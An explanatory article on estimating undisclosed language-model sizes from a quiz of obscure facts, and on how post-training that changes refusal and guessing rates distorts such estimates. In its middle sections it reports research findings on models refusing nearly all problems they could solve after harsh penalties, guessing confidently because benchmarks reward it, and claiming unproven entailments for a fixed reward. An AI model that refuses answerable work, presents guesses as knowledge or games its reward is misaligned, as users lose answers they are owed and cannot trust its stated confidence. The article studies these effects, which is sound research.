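# Correcting estimates of a language model's stored knowledge for refusals and guessing

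## From quiz scores to estimates of model size

A language model's stored knowledge is the set of facts it can produce from memory, without a search engine or a document to consult, under at least one way of asking. Larger models store more facts, and the relation is regular enough that researchers can estimate a model's size from its score on a quiz of obscure facts. Such estimates attract interest because the companies behind the leading commercial models do not disclose the models' sizes. However, some models decline questions they could answer correctly, and others guess at everything and are sometimes right, so a count of right answers reflects these habits as well as knowledge. Any correction for them has to start from how a score is converted into a size estimate.

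### Parameters, training and facts

A model's size is its number of parameters, or weights, which are the numbers the model multiplies and adds to turn a question into a reply. Claessens (2026), in *Un paramètre d'IA, qu'est-ce que c'est*, describes them as small coefficients and warns that a model with ten times as many does not necessarily give better answers.

The weights start out random. During pretraining, the model predicts each token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text from the tokens before it. An algorithm then measures how far off the predictions were and adjusts the weights to make the true text more probable (Greene, 2026, *Compression and Intelligence*). Post-training then shapes how the model replies to people, including how often it says "I don't know". One common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has people compare alternative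 answers and trains the model towards the ones they prefer.

A factual benchmark is a fixed list of questions with known answers. A model's accuracy is the share of all questions that it answers correctly. A refusal, meaning a reply that gives no answer, counts as not correct.

Rare facts indicate a model's size because the model cannot work them out. For example, no rule would let it derive that the town of Eliot, Maine, was founded in 1810. By contrast, *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) notes that a model may add two numbers correctly without ever having seen that sum before.

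Information theory gives the minimum number of bits needed to store such a fact. An outcome to which a predictor assigns probability p takes at least −log₂ p bits to record, a quantity that Greene introduces as surprisal. If two hundred founding years look equally plausible, recording the right one takes log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits, and a model that reliably produces it must hold those bits in its weights. If each fact takes b bits and each parameter can hold c bits, then F unrelated facts need at least F × b / c parameters. Well-known facts take up space too, but nearly every model has them, so they do little to distinguish a large model from a small one.

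### How much a parameter can hold

Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured c by training small models from scratch on invented facts. The training texts were biographies of up to 20 million fictional people, each with a birth date, a birth city, a university, a major, an employer and a place of work. Since they knew how much information the biographies contained, they could calculate the fewest bits a model must hold to reproduce them as accurately as it did. This was about 2 bits per parameter across models of different depths and widths when training presented each fact 1,000 times, and about 1 bit with 100 presentations. The models could also answer questions about the facts, not just recite the training sentences. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than the knowledge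 in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks combined.

Morris and colleagues used random tokens instead of facts. They trained models of 100,000 to 20 million parameters on strings of 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits, so each string carries 704. The strings have no pattern that would allow a shorter encoding, so any bits a trained model saves in encoding them are bits it has memorized. As the researchers enlarged the dataset, the total memorized rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. This is a lower bound on capacity, because training does not necessarily find the best possible weights. Doubling the precision of each weight from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

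The random-label experiments in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) gave a third, much lower figure of 0.78 bits per parameter, or 0.83 when the fitted line had to pass through zero.

Within each set-up, capacity grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so a model that can produce a vast number of unrelated facts must have correspondingly many parameters. However, capacity per parameter differs more than fourfold between experiments, and real training is messier than any of them. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed their biographies with seven times as much junk text and presented each fact 100 times, capacity for the useful facts dropped by a factor of 20. Putting a special marker in front of the useful passages reduced the loss to a factor of 2. Storing the finished weights in 4 bits each cut capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter, while storing them in 8 bits did not reduce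 it. Outsiders rarely know such details about a commercial model.

Dividing the information in a quiz by a model's capacity per parameter also doesn't give a useful estimate of its size, because the quiz samples only a small part of what the model has stored. For example, 1,400 facts at 10 bits each come to 14,000 bits, which would fit into 7,000 parameters at 2 bits per parameter, far fewer than any serious language model has. The evidence about size comes from how obscure the facts can get before the model stops answering correctly.

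On that point there is evidence from ordinary models as well as laboratory ones. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, from fields with millions of publications down to subjects with fewer than fifty, and checked 8,913 references against bibliographic databases. Their main analysis covered 16 models of 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. They fitted the quality of recall with the formula

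quality = σ(α·log₁₀ P + β·log₁₀ S + γ)

where P is the parameter count, S the number of publications on the topic, and σ an S-shaped function that flattens out near 0 and near 1. The other letters are constants that the fit determines. Size and topic frequency together explained 60% of the variance, and between 74% and 94% within single families of models.

Smith and colleagues explain the pattern in terms of signal and noise. A network stores more concepts than it has separate dimensions for, so the stored items interfere with one another. Repetition in the training text strengthens an item, and additional parameters weaken the interference. They say this explanation fits the data, but they don't claim that the data rule out others. The 40% that the formula leaves unexplained matters about as much as the 60% it explains when estimating a model's size from recall, because models of the same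 size from different makers can recall noticeably different amounts.

### The IKP quiz

In 2026, Bojie Li (not the Yuanzhi Li of the biography experiments), chief scientist of the startup Pine AI, used this regularity to estimate model size with a benchmark he named Incompressible Knowledge Probes, or IKP. The main alternative is to infer a commercial service's hardware from its price and speed. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), who independently replicated the first version of IKP in *Sanity-checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, summarize Li's objection that profit margins, request batching and weight compression can throw such estimates off by more than a factor of two.

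IKP has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity, with 200 in each. GPT-5 wrote 401 of them, nearly all easy, because a model is poor at writing questions about things it doesn't know. Li based harder questions on the open database Wikidata (557) and on bibliographic records of computer scientists (345). The remaining 97 came mostly from manual work.

Six reference models, ordered from least to most capable, determined the tiers. A question belongs to the tier of the first model that answers it correctly, or to tier 7 if none does.

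| Tier | First reference model to answer correctly | Parameters | Sample question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.5 billion | What is the capital of Norway? |
| 2 | Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.6 billion | Who composed the Enigma Variations? |
| 3 | Qwen 3 32B | 32 billion | In what year was the Battle of Hastings? |
| 4 | Qwen 3 235B | 235 billion | What is Peter Druschel's field within computer science? |
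| 5 | Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | When was Eliot, Maine, founded? |
| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | undisclosed | What is Jeffrey Helt's field within computer science? |
| 7 | none | – | In what country is Tadekho Hill? |

The difficulty ranking comes from what models get right, so it places the Battle of Hastings above the Enigma Variations, an order few human quizmasters would have chosen. Li discarded about 15% of the candidate questions because a smaller reference model succeeded on them where a larger one failed, usually a sign of an ambiguous answer. Because of this method, a reference model does unusually well in the tier it helped to define. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 94% in tier 6, and Li leaves the Gemini 3 family out of the main list of size estimates for that reason.

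A fact can be obscure in this sense even if its subject is famous. Li compared questions about entities' names with questions about their founding years. For prominent entities, those with articles in at least 16 language editions of Wikipedia, models gave the right name 73% of the time and the right year only 47%. For entities with articles in at most five editions, the figures were 30% and 26%. Thousands of texts may mention a famous bridge, but only a few state when it opened. This fits the biography experiments, in which each fact needed its own repetitions.

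An AI judge, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, labels each reply correct, wrong or a refusal. Questions about researchers have a stricter rule, since a model could easily guess a field such as "computer security" and be right. For full credit, the reply must give the right field and also name a paper, system, institution or co-author. The right field alone earns half a point.

In the general scoring rule, a correct answer scores 1, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −k, where k is the penalty. (Li's paper uses λ for −k.) The first version of IKP set k to 1. The revised version sets it to 0, which gives refusals and wrong answers the same score, so AIMS's *IKP* entry, on a Stanford site that catalogues benchmarks, describes refusals as counting as wrong.

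The overall score is the average of the seven tier scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model outside the Gemini 3 family, scored 99, 100, 99, 95, 82, 58 and 22% on tiers 1 to 7, and the unrounded scores average 79.5%. It answered 80.5% of all scored questions correctly. This figure is slightly higher because the revised scoring leaves out 89 ambiguous or faulty questions, most of them from the harder tiers. Weighting the tiers equally prevents these removals from giving the easier tiers more influence on the overall score.

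### From score to parameters

To convert scores into sizes, Li needed models whose size is public. Open-weight models, whose makers publish the weights for download, supply them. Li fitted a straight line to the scores of 93 such models from 19 vendors, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters:

A = 0.159 · log₁₀(N) + 0.242

Here A is the score as a fraction and N is the number of parameters in billions. This line is the size curve. It predicts a score of 24.2% for a model with 1 billion parameters, 40.1% for 10 billion, 56.0% for 100 billion and 71.9% for 1 trillion. Its R², the share of the variation in scores it accounts for, is 0.910.

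For N, Li counts all of a model's parameters, which matters for mixture-of-experts models. These divide much of their network into blocks, called "experts", and use only a few of them for each token. Among the 41 such models in the set, total parameters explained 67% of the variation in scores, while the parameters used for each token explained only 41%. Allen-Zhu and Li's biography experiments also support counting all parameters. Models with 32 experts lost only a factor of 1.3 in capacity, although they used 8.8% of their parameters at a time.

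Capacity grows in proportion to the number of parameters, but the score grows with the logarithm, largely because of the tiers. Within a tier, accuracy stays low in small models, climbs over a certain range of sizes and then levels off, and that range differs from tier to tier. Between the smallest and largest open-weight models, a tenfold increase in size adds about 30 percentage points in tier 4, 7 in tier 1, where most models already get everything right, and 2 in tier 7, where nearly all models score poorly. The average over all seven tiers is 15.9 points, which is the slope of the curve. Each reference model is several times larger than the one before, so each severalfold increase in size brings another tier within reach. A quiz with a different mix of questions would have a different slope, so the 0.159 applies only to IKP.

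Estimating an undisclosed size means solving the equation for N:

N = 10^((A − 0.242) / 0.159)

For Gemini 2.5 Pro, with A = 0.795, the steps are:

1. 0.795 − 0.242 = 0.553
2. 0.553 / 0.159 = 3.48
3. 10^3.48 ≈ 3,000 billion, or 3.0 trillion parameters

This is the model's effective size, the parameter count at which the size curve gives the model's score. The true count may differ, since open-weight models scatter around the curve. Li expresses this scatter as a prediction band meant to contain the true size 90% of the time. The band extends a factor of 3.2 either way, here from about 0.94 trillion to 9.6 trillion parameters.

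Even that is probably too narrow at the top end. The largest model used to fit the curve has 1.6 trillion parameters, and very few others come near a trillion, so an estimate of 3.0 trillion extends the curve beyond the sizes at which it could be checked. Within the range of known sizes, Li removed each model in turn, refitted the curve and predicted the missing model's size. The typical error was a factor of 1.48, and 72% of predictions fell within a factor of 2. One large error was for Nemotron-70B, which has 70 billion parameters but was estimated to have about 490 billion.

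An R² of 0.91 may suggest more precision than this. The trouble lies in the inversion. A slope of 15.9 points per factor of ten is gentle when one predicts scores from sizes, and becomes very steep in the opposite direction:

| Difference in score | Difference in estimated size |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 16% |
| 4.8 points | factor of 2 |
| 8 points | factor of 3.2, the width of the band on either side |
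| 15.9 points | factor of 10 |

GPT-5.5 Pro scored 83.4%, which gives an estimate of 5.3 trillion parameters. The ordinary GPT-5.5 scored 82.6%, less than one point lower, and its estimate is 4.7 trillion. Anything else that changes the score also changes the estimate. If a model declines 5% of the questions, all of which it would have answered correctly, its estimated size falls by about half even though its weights are the same. Li therefore treats the estimates for models that refuse many questions as lower bounds.

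### Why reasoning tests serve worse

Vendors already publish scores on several well-known benchmarks, which might make a special quiz unnecessary, so Li compared IKP with four of them. GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions that are hard to answer by web search. MMLU is a multiple-choice test across dozens of academic and professional subjects, and MMLU-Pro is a harder variant with more emphasis on reasoning. SimpleQA, from OpenAI, consists of questions with short factual answers. For each benchmark, Li fitted score against model size, then did the same for IKP on the same models.

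| Benchmark | Models | R² with size | R² of IKP on the same models | Change in score per month at a fixed size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 30 | 0.52 | 0.90 | +1.99 points |
| MMLU-Pro | 25 | 0.69 | 0.90 | +0.82 points |
| MMLU | 30 | 0.71 | 0.89 | +0.58 points |
| SimpleQA | 10 | 0.90 | 0.99 | +0.03 points |

The last column explains most of the difference. Developers keep finding ways to make models reason better without adding weights, partly because one method of solving problems works for countless questions. On GPQA Diamond, scores for models of a given size rise by about 24 points a year, so the same score could come from a large model one year or a much smaller one the next. Storing more facts, such as founding years, does take more weights. Li estimated the drift on IKP at 0.13 points a month across 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026,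 too little to distinguish from zero. If knowledge per parameter had improved as quickly as earlier research had found for general capability, the drift would have been about 1.3 points a month.

The comparison gives IKP some advantage. Li ran every IKP test under one procedure, whereas the other scores came from vendors, who choose their own settings. Five of the six models that sorted the questions into tiers are also among the 93 used for the size curve. The SimpleQA row covers only ten models, too few to show that IKP is much better than another purely factual quiz. The contrast with GPQA Diamond is harder to dismiss, because the monthly drift is a plausible cause.

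The absence of drift has also held up under outside checks. Sturb and LawrenceC repeated the analysis on the first version of IKP with allowances for vendor and model family, without the models' extended-thinking variants, and without the open-weight reference models. In every case the change stayed within 0.4 points a month of zero. They consider the core idea of measuring size through memory sound, but are much more sceptical about the size estimates for closed models. Their own corrections to the scoring and the question set lowered the estimates for the top commercial models from around 10 trillion parameters to around 1.5 trillion, and they do not claim that the lower figure is correct either.

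## How training for refusal or for confident answers shifts accuracy

During post-training, developers can make a model more likely to refuse or to guess, sometimes without meaning to. Either change affects its score on a quiz such as IKP, even if its stored knowledge stays the same.

### The threshold model

For each question, a model has some chance p of being right if it tries. In the simplest account of refusal, it answers when p is above a threshold t and declines otherwise. Its accuracy is then

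accuracy = (sum of p over the questions with p > t) / (number of all questions)

The values of p reflect the model's stored knowledge, and t reflects its readiness to answer. Accuracy can only fall as t rises, because the model loses some chance of a correct answer each time it refuses.

A scoring rule implies a best threshold. With a penalty of k for a wrong answer, answering earns, on average,

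p · 1 − (1 − p) · k = p(1 + k) − k

Answering has a higher expected score than refusing, which earns 0 points, when the confidence p is above the break-even value k/(1 + k). Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trace this rule to a 1970 paper by Chow on classifiers that may reject an input.

The table below applies the rule to an invented quiz of 100 questions. The model has a 95% chance of being right on each of 40 questions, 60% on each of 20, 30% on each of another 20 and 5% on each of the last 20.

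| Penalty k | Break-even confidence | Correct | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 57 | 43 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.2 | 56 | 24 | 20 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 38 | 2 | 60 |

The model's knowledge is the same in every row, yet its accuracy ranges from 57% to 38%. On IKP's size curve, a 19-point gap corresponds to about a 16-fold difference in parameter count.

A model loses little accuracy by refusing only the questions it is least likely to get right. Raising the threshold from 0 to 0.2 removes 19 wrong answers and one correct one, whereas raising it from 0.5 to 0.8 removes 8 wrong answers and 12 correct ones. Accuracy therefore falls mainly when the model refuses questions it would probably have got right.

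A real model can't access p directly, so it has to decide whether to answer using an internal estimate. If the estimate is consistently too high, the model answers questions it should decline, which produces the same counts as a lower threshold would. If the estimate is noisy, the model declines questions about some facts it has stored firmly and guesses about others it hasn't stored.

### Rewards for guessing and for declining

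Models start guessing because pretraining teaches them to produce plausible text whether or not they have stored the relevant fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) derive a lower limit on the resulting error rate for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text occur only once, a base model (one that has had no post-training) should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. They also asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's own birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

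Post-training could teach the model to decline such questions, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual benchmarks discourage this. Most give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so k and the break-even confidence are both 0. A model that admits uncertainty therefore scores lower than an otherwise identical model that guesses. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave only partial credit.

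"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. This penalty is the break-even formula solved for k. It is 9 points at a threshold of 0.9 and 3 points at 0.75 (the paper prints 2, apparently by mistake).

Kalai and colleagues base this argument on incentives and did not train models to test it. The pressure towards guessing would be weaker if developers used benchmark scores only to select models, not as the training reward.

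Developers can also train a model to refuse more often, by fine-tuning it on examples of "I don't know" or by deducting reward for wrong answers. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) summarizes 2024 work by Yang and colleagues and by Cheng and colleagues, who trained models to decline questions beyond their knowledge. Accuracy improved on the questions the models still answered, but the share of all questions answered correctly fell. The threshold model predicts this pattern, because a higher threshold removes mostly wrong answers but also some right ones.

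### Training runs that differ only in the penalty

Bottman and Oblomkov tested the effect of the penalty for wrong answers directly. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on grade-school maths problems with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −k for a wrong answer. (They write k as λ, with the opposite sign to Li's λ.) Only k and the random seed differed between runs.

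Bottman and Oblomkov trained the model with GRPO, which samples eight replies to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Before training, 70.1% of the model's answers were correct, so an attempt scored 0.701 − 0.299k points on average, where k is the penalty for a wrong answer. A refusal scored 0, which is better than the average attempt when k exceeds 2.34. They chose penalties above and below 2.34 and tested each model on 500 new problems after 100 training steps.

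| Penalty k | Break-even confidence | Runs | Problems refused after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 0.37 | 2 | 1% and 3% |
| 1.9 | 0.65 | 1 | 3% |
| 2.9 | 0.75 | 1 | 6% |
| 9.4 | 0.90 | 2 | at least 99% in both |

The untrained model refused 2% of problems and solved most of those it tried. After training with the harshest penalty, it would score close to zero on any count of correct answers.

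The model kept answering in the run at k = 2.9, even though that value is above the predicted limit. Its accuracy on the training problems it attempted rose past 75% within 40 steps, and from then on answering had a higher expected reward than refusing. At k = 9.4 the model would have needed 90% accuracy, but it reached only 80% in one run and 77% in the other before it stopped attempting problems. Accuracy seems less likely to rise enough to keep a model answering when the questions are about obscure facts, because the practice that improves its arithmetic cannot supply a founding year it never stored.

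These results also show a weakness in the threshold model, under which a model should keep answering questions it is sure to get right. At k = 9.4, the trained models refused even problems that the original had solved in eight attempts out of eight. The reward had increased refusal overall, regardless of the problems' difficulty. Difficulty did have some effect at k = 2.9, where the model declined 11% of the problems that the original had solved at most five times in eight, and 1% of the others.

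The exact limit of 2.34 has no wider significance, because it comes from one or two runs per penalty on a model far smaller than any commercial one. But the runs do show that changing only the reward can take a model from answering nearly everything to answering nearly nothing. Bottman and Oblomkov cite similar collapses in earlier work, including a 2025 study by Mohamadi and colleagues in which excess refusals faded under one penalty and became universal under a harsher one.

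### Penalizing needless refusals

According to Bottman and Oblomkov, Song and colleagues found in 2025 that reinforcement learning on answerable problems alone made models less likely to decline maths problems with no solution. Adding unsolvable problems to the training and rewarding models for refusing them restored the refusals.

Liang and colleagues built on that approach with Abstain-R1, a model of 3 billion parameters. Their reward depends on whether a problem can be solved:

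| Reply | Solvable problem | Unsolvable problem |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | – |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know", without correctly naming what is missing | −1 | 0.3 |
| "I don't know", correctly naming what is missing | – | 1 |

About 70% of the problems in this stage were solvable. Liang and colleagues report that the finished model refused more of the unanswerable questions and still performed well on the answerable ones.

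The deduction for needless refusals favors guessing on factual questions. Suppose a question clearly has an answer, but the model is very unlikely to produce it. A guess earns at least 0 and a refusal earns −1, so guessing is better however small p is. Even if a correct refusal earns the full point and the model has no chance of answering correctly, refusing is better on average only when the chance that the question is unanswerable exceeds one half.

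Every question in IKP is supposed to have an answer, so a model trained only on this reward should guess at nearly all of them, even if it does well on tests of when to abstain.

### Errors and refusals across a public training pipeline

The Allen Institute for AI released versions of Tulu 3 from the middle of post-training, which developers of commercial models do not do. Tulu 3 starts from Meta's base model Llama 3.1 8B and goes through three steps. First, supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate example replies. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then makes preferred replies more probable relative to rejected ones. Finally, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) rewards answers that a program verifies as correct.

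In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked the model 22,267 factual questions at each stage. They counted a reply as confident if the model assigned its tokens an average probability of at least 0.95.

| Stage | Confident errors | As share of all questions | Confident correct answers, as share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 63 | 0.28% | 6.5% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 258 | 1.16% | 13.3% |
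| After DPO | 621 | 2.79% | 21.3% |
| After RLVR | 852 | 3.83% | 24.6% |

Confident errors rose almost fourteenfold. Confident correct answers also rose, so part of the change was a general increase in the model's confidence. But its confident replies also became less accurate, falling from 96% correct to 87%.

In a separate comparison, Huang and colleagues found that the chat format accounts for some of the increase. An instruction-tuned version of Mistral 7B made 1,630 confident errors in its usual chat format and 864 when prompted like a base model, while the base model made 63. Other tables in the paper give conflicting results on whether instruction tuning raises or lowers accuracy, so the study is better evidence about confidence than about accuracy.

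Huang and colleagues did not track refusals. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko et al., 2025) tracked them across the same Tulu 3 stages, using questions that a model ought to decline. On most kinds of question, appropriate refusals tended to increase through supervised fine-tuning and DPO, but on questions with missing context they dropped sharply during supervised fine-tuning. Appropriate refusals declined after RLVR.

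Appropriate refusals and confident errors both grew during the first two steps. Both can grow because the two studies used different questions, and because training can make a model more decisive about answering and about declining. In the last step, refusals fell while confident errors kept rising, as a lower threshold for answering would produce. A program that checks only for the right answer gives no credit for "I don't know".

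The pattern extends beyond Tulu 3. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026) cites another result from Kirichenko and colleagues, who found that abstention fell by an average of 24% after fine-tuning for reasoning, based on two pairs of models. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) compared three post-training stages of four open recipes. On multiple-choice questions, models' overconfidence was 9.3 percentage points higher after preference tuning than after supervised fine-tuning.

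Moon's results also indicate that training recipes differ widely in how often the resulting models decline to answer. Given the same factual questions and told to abstain below 75% confidence, the checkpoints of OLMo 3 (7 billion parameters) declined 48% to 70% of the questions, while those of Tulu 3 (8 billion) declined 5% to 6%. Differences in knowledge may explain some of this gap, but hardly all of it, since the models are so close in size.

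### Refusals of harmful requests

A model may also decline because a request looks dangerous or invades someone's privacy. Ravikumar recommends keeping these refusals out of capability scores. Training a model to refuse harmful requests could still affect its scores on a factual quiz if it made the model more reluctant to answer in general.

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, looked for a mechanism shared by the two kinds of refusal. They wrote 213 sets of four prompts. In each set, one prompt asks about something fictional or otherwise unknowable, another asks for something harmful or private, and each has a harmless, answerable counterpart. They recorded the activations (the numbers that a network passes from layer to layer) for each prompt and calculated the average difference in activations between the refused prompts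 and their counterparts.

These differences pointed in similar directions for the two kinds of refusal. At the layer where they were most similar, their cosine similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79 in all six models (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions). A classifier trained to detect safety refusals also sorted 80% to 86% of the knowledge prompts correctly, but one trained on knowledge refusals sorted only 58% to 63% of the safety prompts correctly, not far above chance.

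They also found that tuning models for safety first and for knowledge refusals afterwards substantially reduced both general ability and correct answers to knowledge questions. The reverse order preserved them. This is the most direct evidence that one kind of refusal can spread to the other, although it concerns the two kinds of tuning combined, not safety training alone.

Other measurements suggest that safety refusals are more separate from how a model handles tasks it can't do. In *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026), the activation direction for recognizing an impossible maths or coding problem had an average cosine similarity of only 0.087 with the direction for safety refusals, across 11 models. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 categories of refusal and finds that safety refusals resemble one another more than they resemble refusals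 over a model's limited abilities. Yet pushing a model's activations along the direction for any category had much the same effect on how often it refused, which suggests that the categories partly share a mechanism.

These findings are consistent if models detect danger and ignorance separately but produce both kinds of refusal through partly shared mechanisms. Son and colleagues may have found more overlap than they would have with ordinary questions, because their knowledge prompts cover sensitive topics such as personal data and cybersecurity. None of these studies used obscure but harmless facts, so it is unknown how much safety training lowers scores on a quiz like IKP. Its questions about individual computer scientists are an obvious place to look for refusals on privacy grounds.

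### Knowledge and refusal inside the model

If recall and refusal are separate steps, a model's activations may contain signs of knowledge or ignorance that its replies do not reflect. In 2025, Anthropic described such a separation in one of its Claude models, where a "can't answer" circuit is active by default and familiar names suppress it.

On this account, a model might confidently guess the opening year of a famous bridge because it recognizes the bridge. It might also decline to give the founding year of an obscure village, even though it has stored that year.

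Ferrando and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, also found internal signals of familiarity. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity down into many separate features. Some features distinguished known from unknown names across players, songs, cities and films, most clearly from about the ninth layer onwards. To check this, they tested 283 titles of songs released after the models' training data ended. The features for unknown names were more active on these titles, and those for known names were less active.

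A model may answer a question even when its activations indicate that the question is unanswerable. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a simple classifier applied to the activations at layer 15 distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions with a balanced accuracy of 97.4%. Yet the model declined to answer only 24.4% of the unanswerable questions, compared with about 27% of the answerable ones, so its refusals were almost unrelated to answerability.

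This experiment provides less evidence about stored facts than it may seem to. Many of the unanswerable questions were hypothetical or subjective, and a classifier can recognize those from their wording. The model may also have refused some answerable questions because it lacked the answers.

Bottman and Oblomkov compared models before and after training on a logic task, in which the models had to decide whether a statement follows from given facts and rules. The models received a fixed reward for claiming that it does, even without a valid proof. In ten runs, the models ended up making this claim almost every time.

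A classifier fitted to the activations from before training still ranked the true and false cases correctly in 92% to 99% of pairs. But the false cases had shifted towards the true ones, so the classifier, with its original cutoff, labelled 55% to 98% of the false cases as true. The models' activations therefore still distinguished true from false cases after their answers had stopped doing so. This was a reasoning task, so the result does not carry over directly to memorized facts.

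Finding a signal in a model's activations does not prove that the model uses it to decide whether to answer. Moon cites one piece of causal evidence, a 2026 study in which Kumaran and colleagues found that confidence drives abstention in one model.

### Forgetting during post-training

The analysis so far assumes that training moves the threshold and leaves the values of p fixed. But post-training changes the weights and may damage some of the facts stored in them. A low score would then partly reflect lost knowledge.

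*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) reports that learning new facts during fine-tuning made a model forget some facts it had known well. The experiment fine-tuned the model on a mixture of facts it knew well and facts it did not know, then tested it on other facts it had known well. Fine-tuning data that contains many facts new to a model could therefore lower its quiz score even if the model never refuses.

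Ordinary post-training seems to cause limited forgetting. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) finds low to moderate forgetting after instruction tuning, along with some improvements in existing abilities, particularly mathematics. Both effects tend to shrink as models get larger. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports that supervised fine-tuning causes larger losses than reinforcement learning on tasks other than the one being trained. Both studies cover a range of abilities, and a model could lose rare facts without much change in its average score.

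A model can also retain part of a fact it gets wrong. Huang and colleagues checked where the right answer ranked among the possible first tokens when tuned models were confidently wrong. On TriviaQA, which has more questions about well-known subjects, the median rank was 6 for a Mistral model and 5 for a Qwen model. On PopQA, which covers more obscure subjects, it was 42 and 16. A median rank of 5 or 6 suggests that some trace of the fact remains, but it doesn't show whether post-training lowered the right answer's rank or the base model never ranked it first.

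Forgetting and refusal need different corrections because making a model answer recovers only the facts it still knows. The size curve already accounts for some forgetting, to the extent that the open-weight models behind it went through similar post-training. Their scores would then include a typical loss, and the estimate would be misleading only for a model that forgot unusually much or little. The curve also includes typical refusal rates, but this helps much less because models vary so widely in how often they refuse.

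## Counting correct, wrong and refused answers separately

Correcting a size estimate for refusals and guesses starts with separate counts of the questions a model answered correctly, answered wrongly and refused to answer.

### What to record

Testers should count correct, wrong and refused answers separately in each difficulty tier, because models rarely refuse easy questions. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) reports the shares of correct and wrong answers in each tier for 201 models, and the remainders are refusals. The remainders show that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused almost no questions in tiers 1 to 3, 15% in tier 5 and 67% in tier 7.

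The wording of the prompt also affects how often a model refuses or answers wrongly. IKP's questions about computer scientists end by telling the model to say so if it doesn't know the person. Its questions about founding years have no such instruction, and models' rates of wrong answers on them reached 37% to 47%, partly because almost any four-digit year looks plausible. In tiers 5 to 7, 259 of the 600 questions are about computer scientists, so refusal rates there depend partly on how a model responds to that instruction. A useful record therefore also includes the type of question, the model's settings, the date and the full text of each reply.

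### Four measures from one set of counts

Let c be the number of correct answers, w the number of wrong answers, r the number of refusals and n their total. The table shows four measures for three models, calculated from their results per 100 questions in IKP's tier 5. Rounding can change the number of refusals by about one.

| | Formula | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
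| Correct | c | 77 | 15 | 82 |
| Wrong | w | 8 | 1 | 18 |
| Refused | r | 15 | 84 | 0 |
| Accuracy | c / n | 77% | 15% | 82% |
| Attempt rate | (c + w) / n | 85% | 16% | 100% |
| Accuracy on attempted questions | c / (c + w) | 91% | 94% | 82% |
| Hallucination rate | w / (w + r) | 35% | 1% | 100% |

Overall accuracy equals the attempt rate multiplied by the accuracy on attempted questions. A model can therefore score low because it rarely answers or because its answers are often wrong. Claude Sonnet 4 scores low in this tier entirely because it rarely answers.

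The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model either answered wrongly or refused. It reflects the model's tendency to answer instead of refusing, so it doesn't measure how much the model knows. GPT-4.1 has the worst possible rate but also the most correct answers in the table.

Authors use the same term for different fractions, so a quoted rate should be given with its formula. In his discussion, Li divides wrong answers by the total of wrong answers and refusals, but in his full table of results he divides them by all questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate in tier 5 is 35% by the first method and 8% by the second.

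Accuracy on attempted questions can also mislead if a tester calculates it over a whole quiz. With the seven tiers weighted equally, it is 96% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 89% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Most of that gap comes from Sonnet 4 skipping the hard questions, which leaves it with an easier set. In tier 6, Sonnet 4 was right on only about 40% of its attempts, compared with 66% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although the 40% is based on roughly ten questions.

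### What a merged dataset loses

Many published datasets record only whether each answer was correct. The IKP response matrix that AIMS distributes covers 1,400 questions and 170 models, and it codes each observed result as 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong answer or refusal. A researcher can calculate accuracy from it, but none of the other three measures.

Two small OpenAI models show what disappears. GPT-4o mini scored 55.4% on IKP and GPT-5 mini 55.5%, and their accuracy differs by no more than one percentage point in any tier. The size curve gives both about 92 billion parameters. Their behavior on the questions they did not get right was almost opposite:

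| | GPT-4o mini | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 5: correct / wrong / refused | 25 / 48 / 27% | 25 / 2 / 73% |
| Tier 6: correct / wrong / refused | 7 / 71 / 22% | 7 / 3 / 90% |
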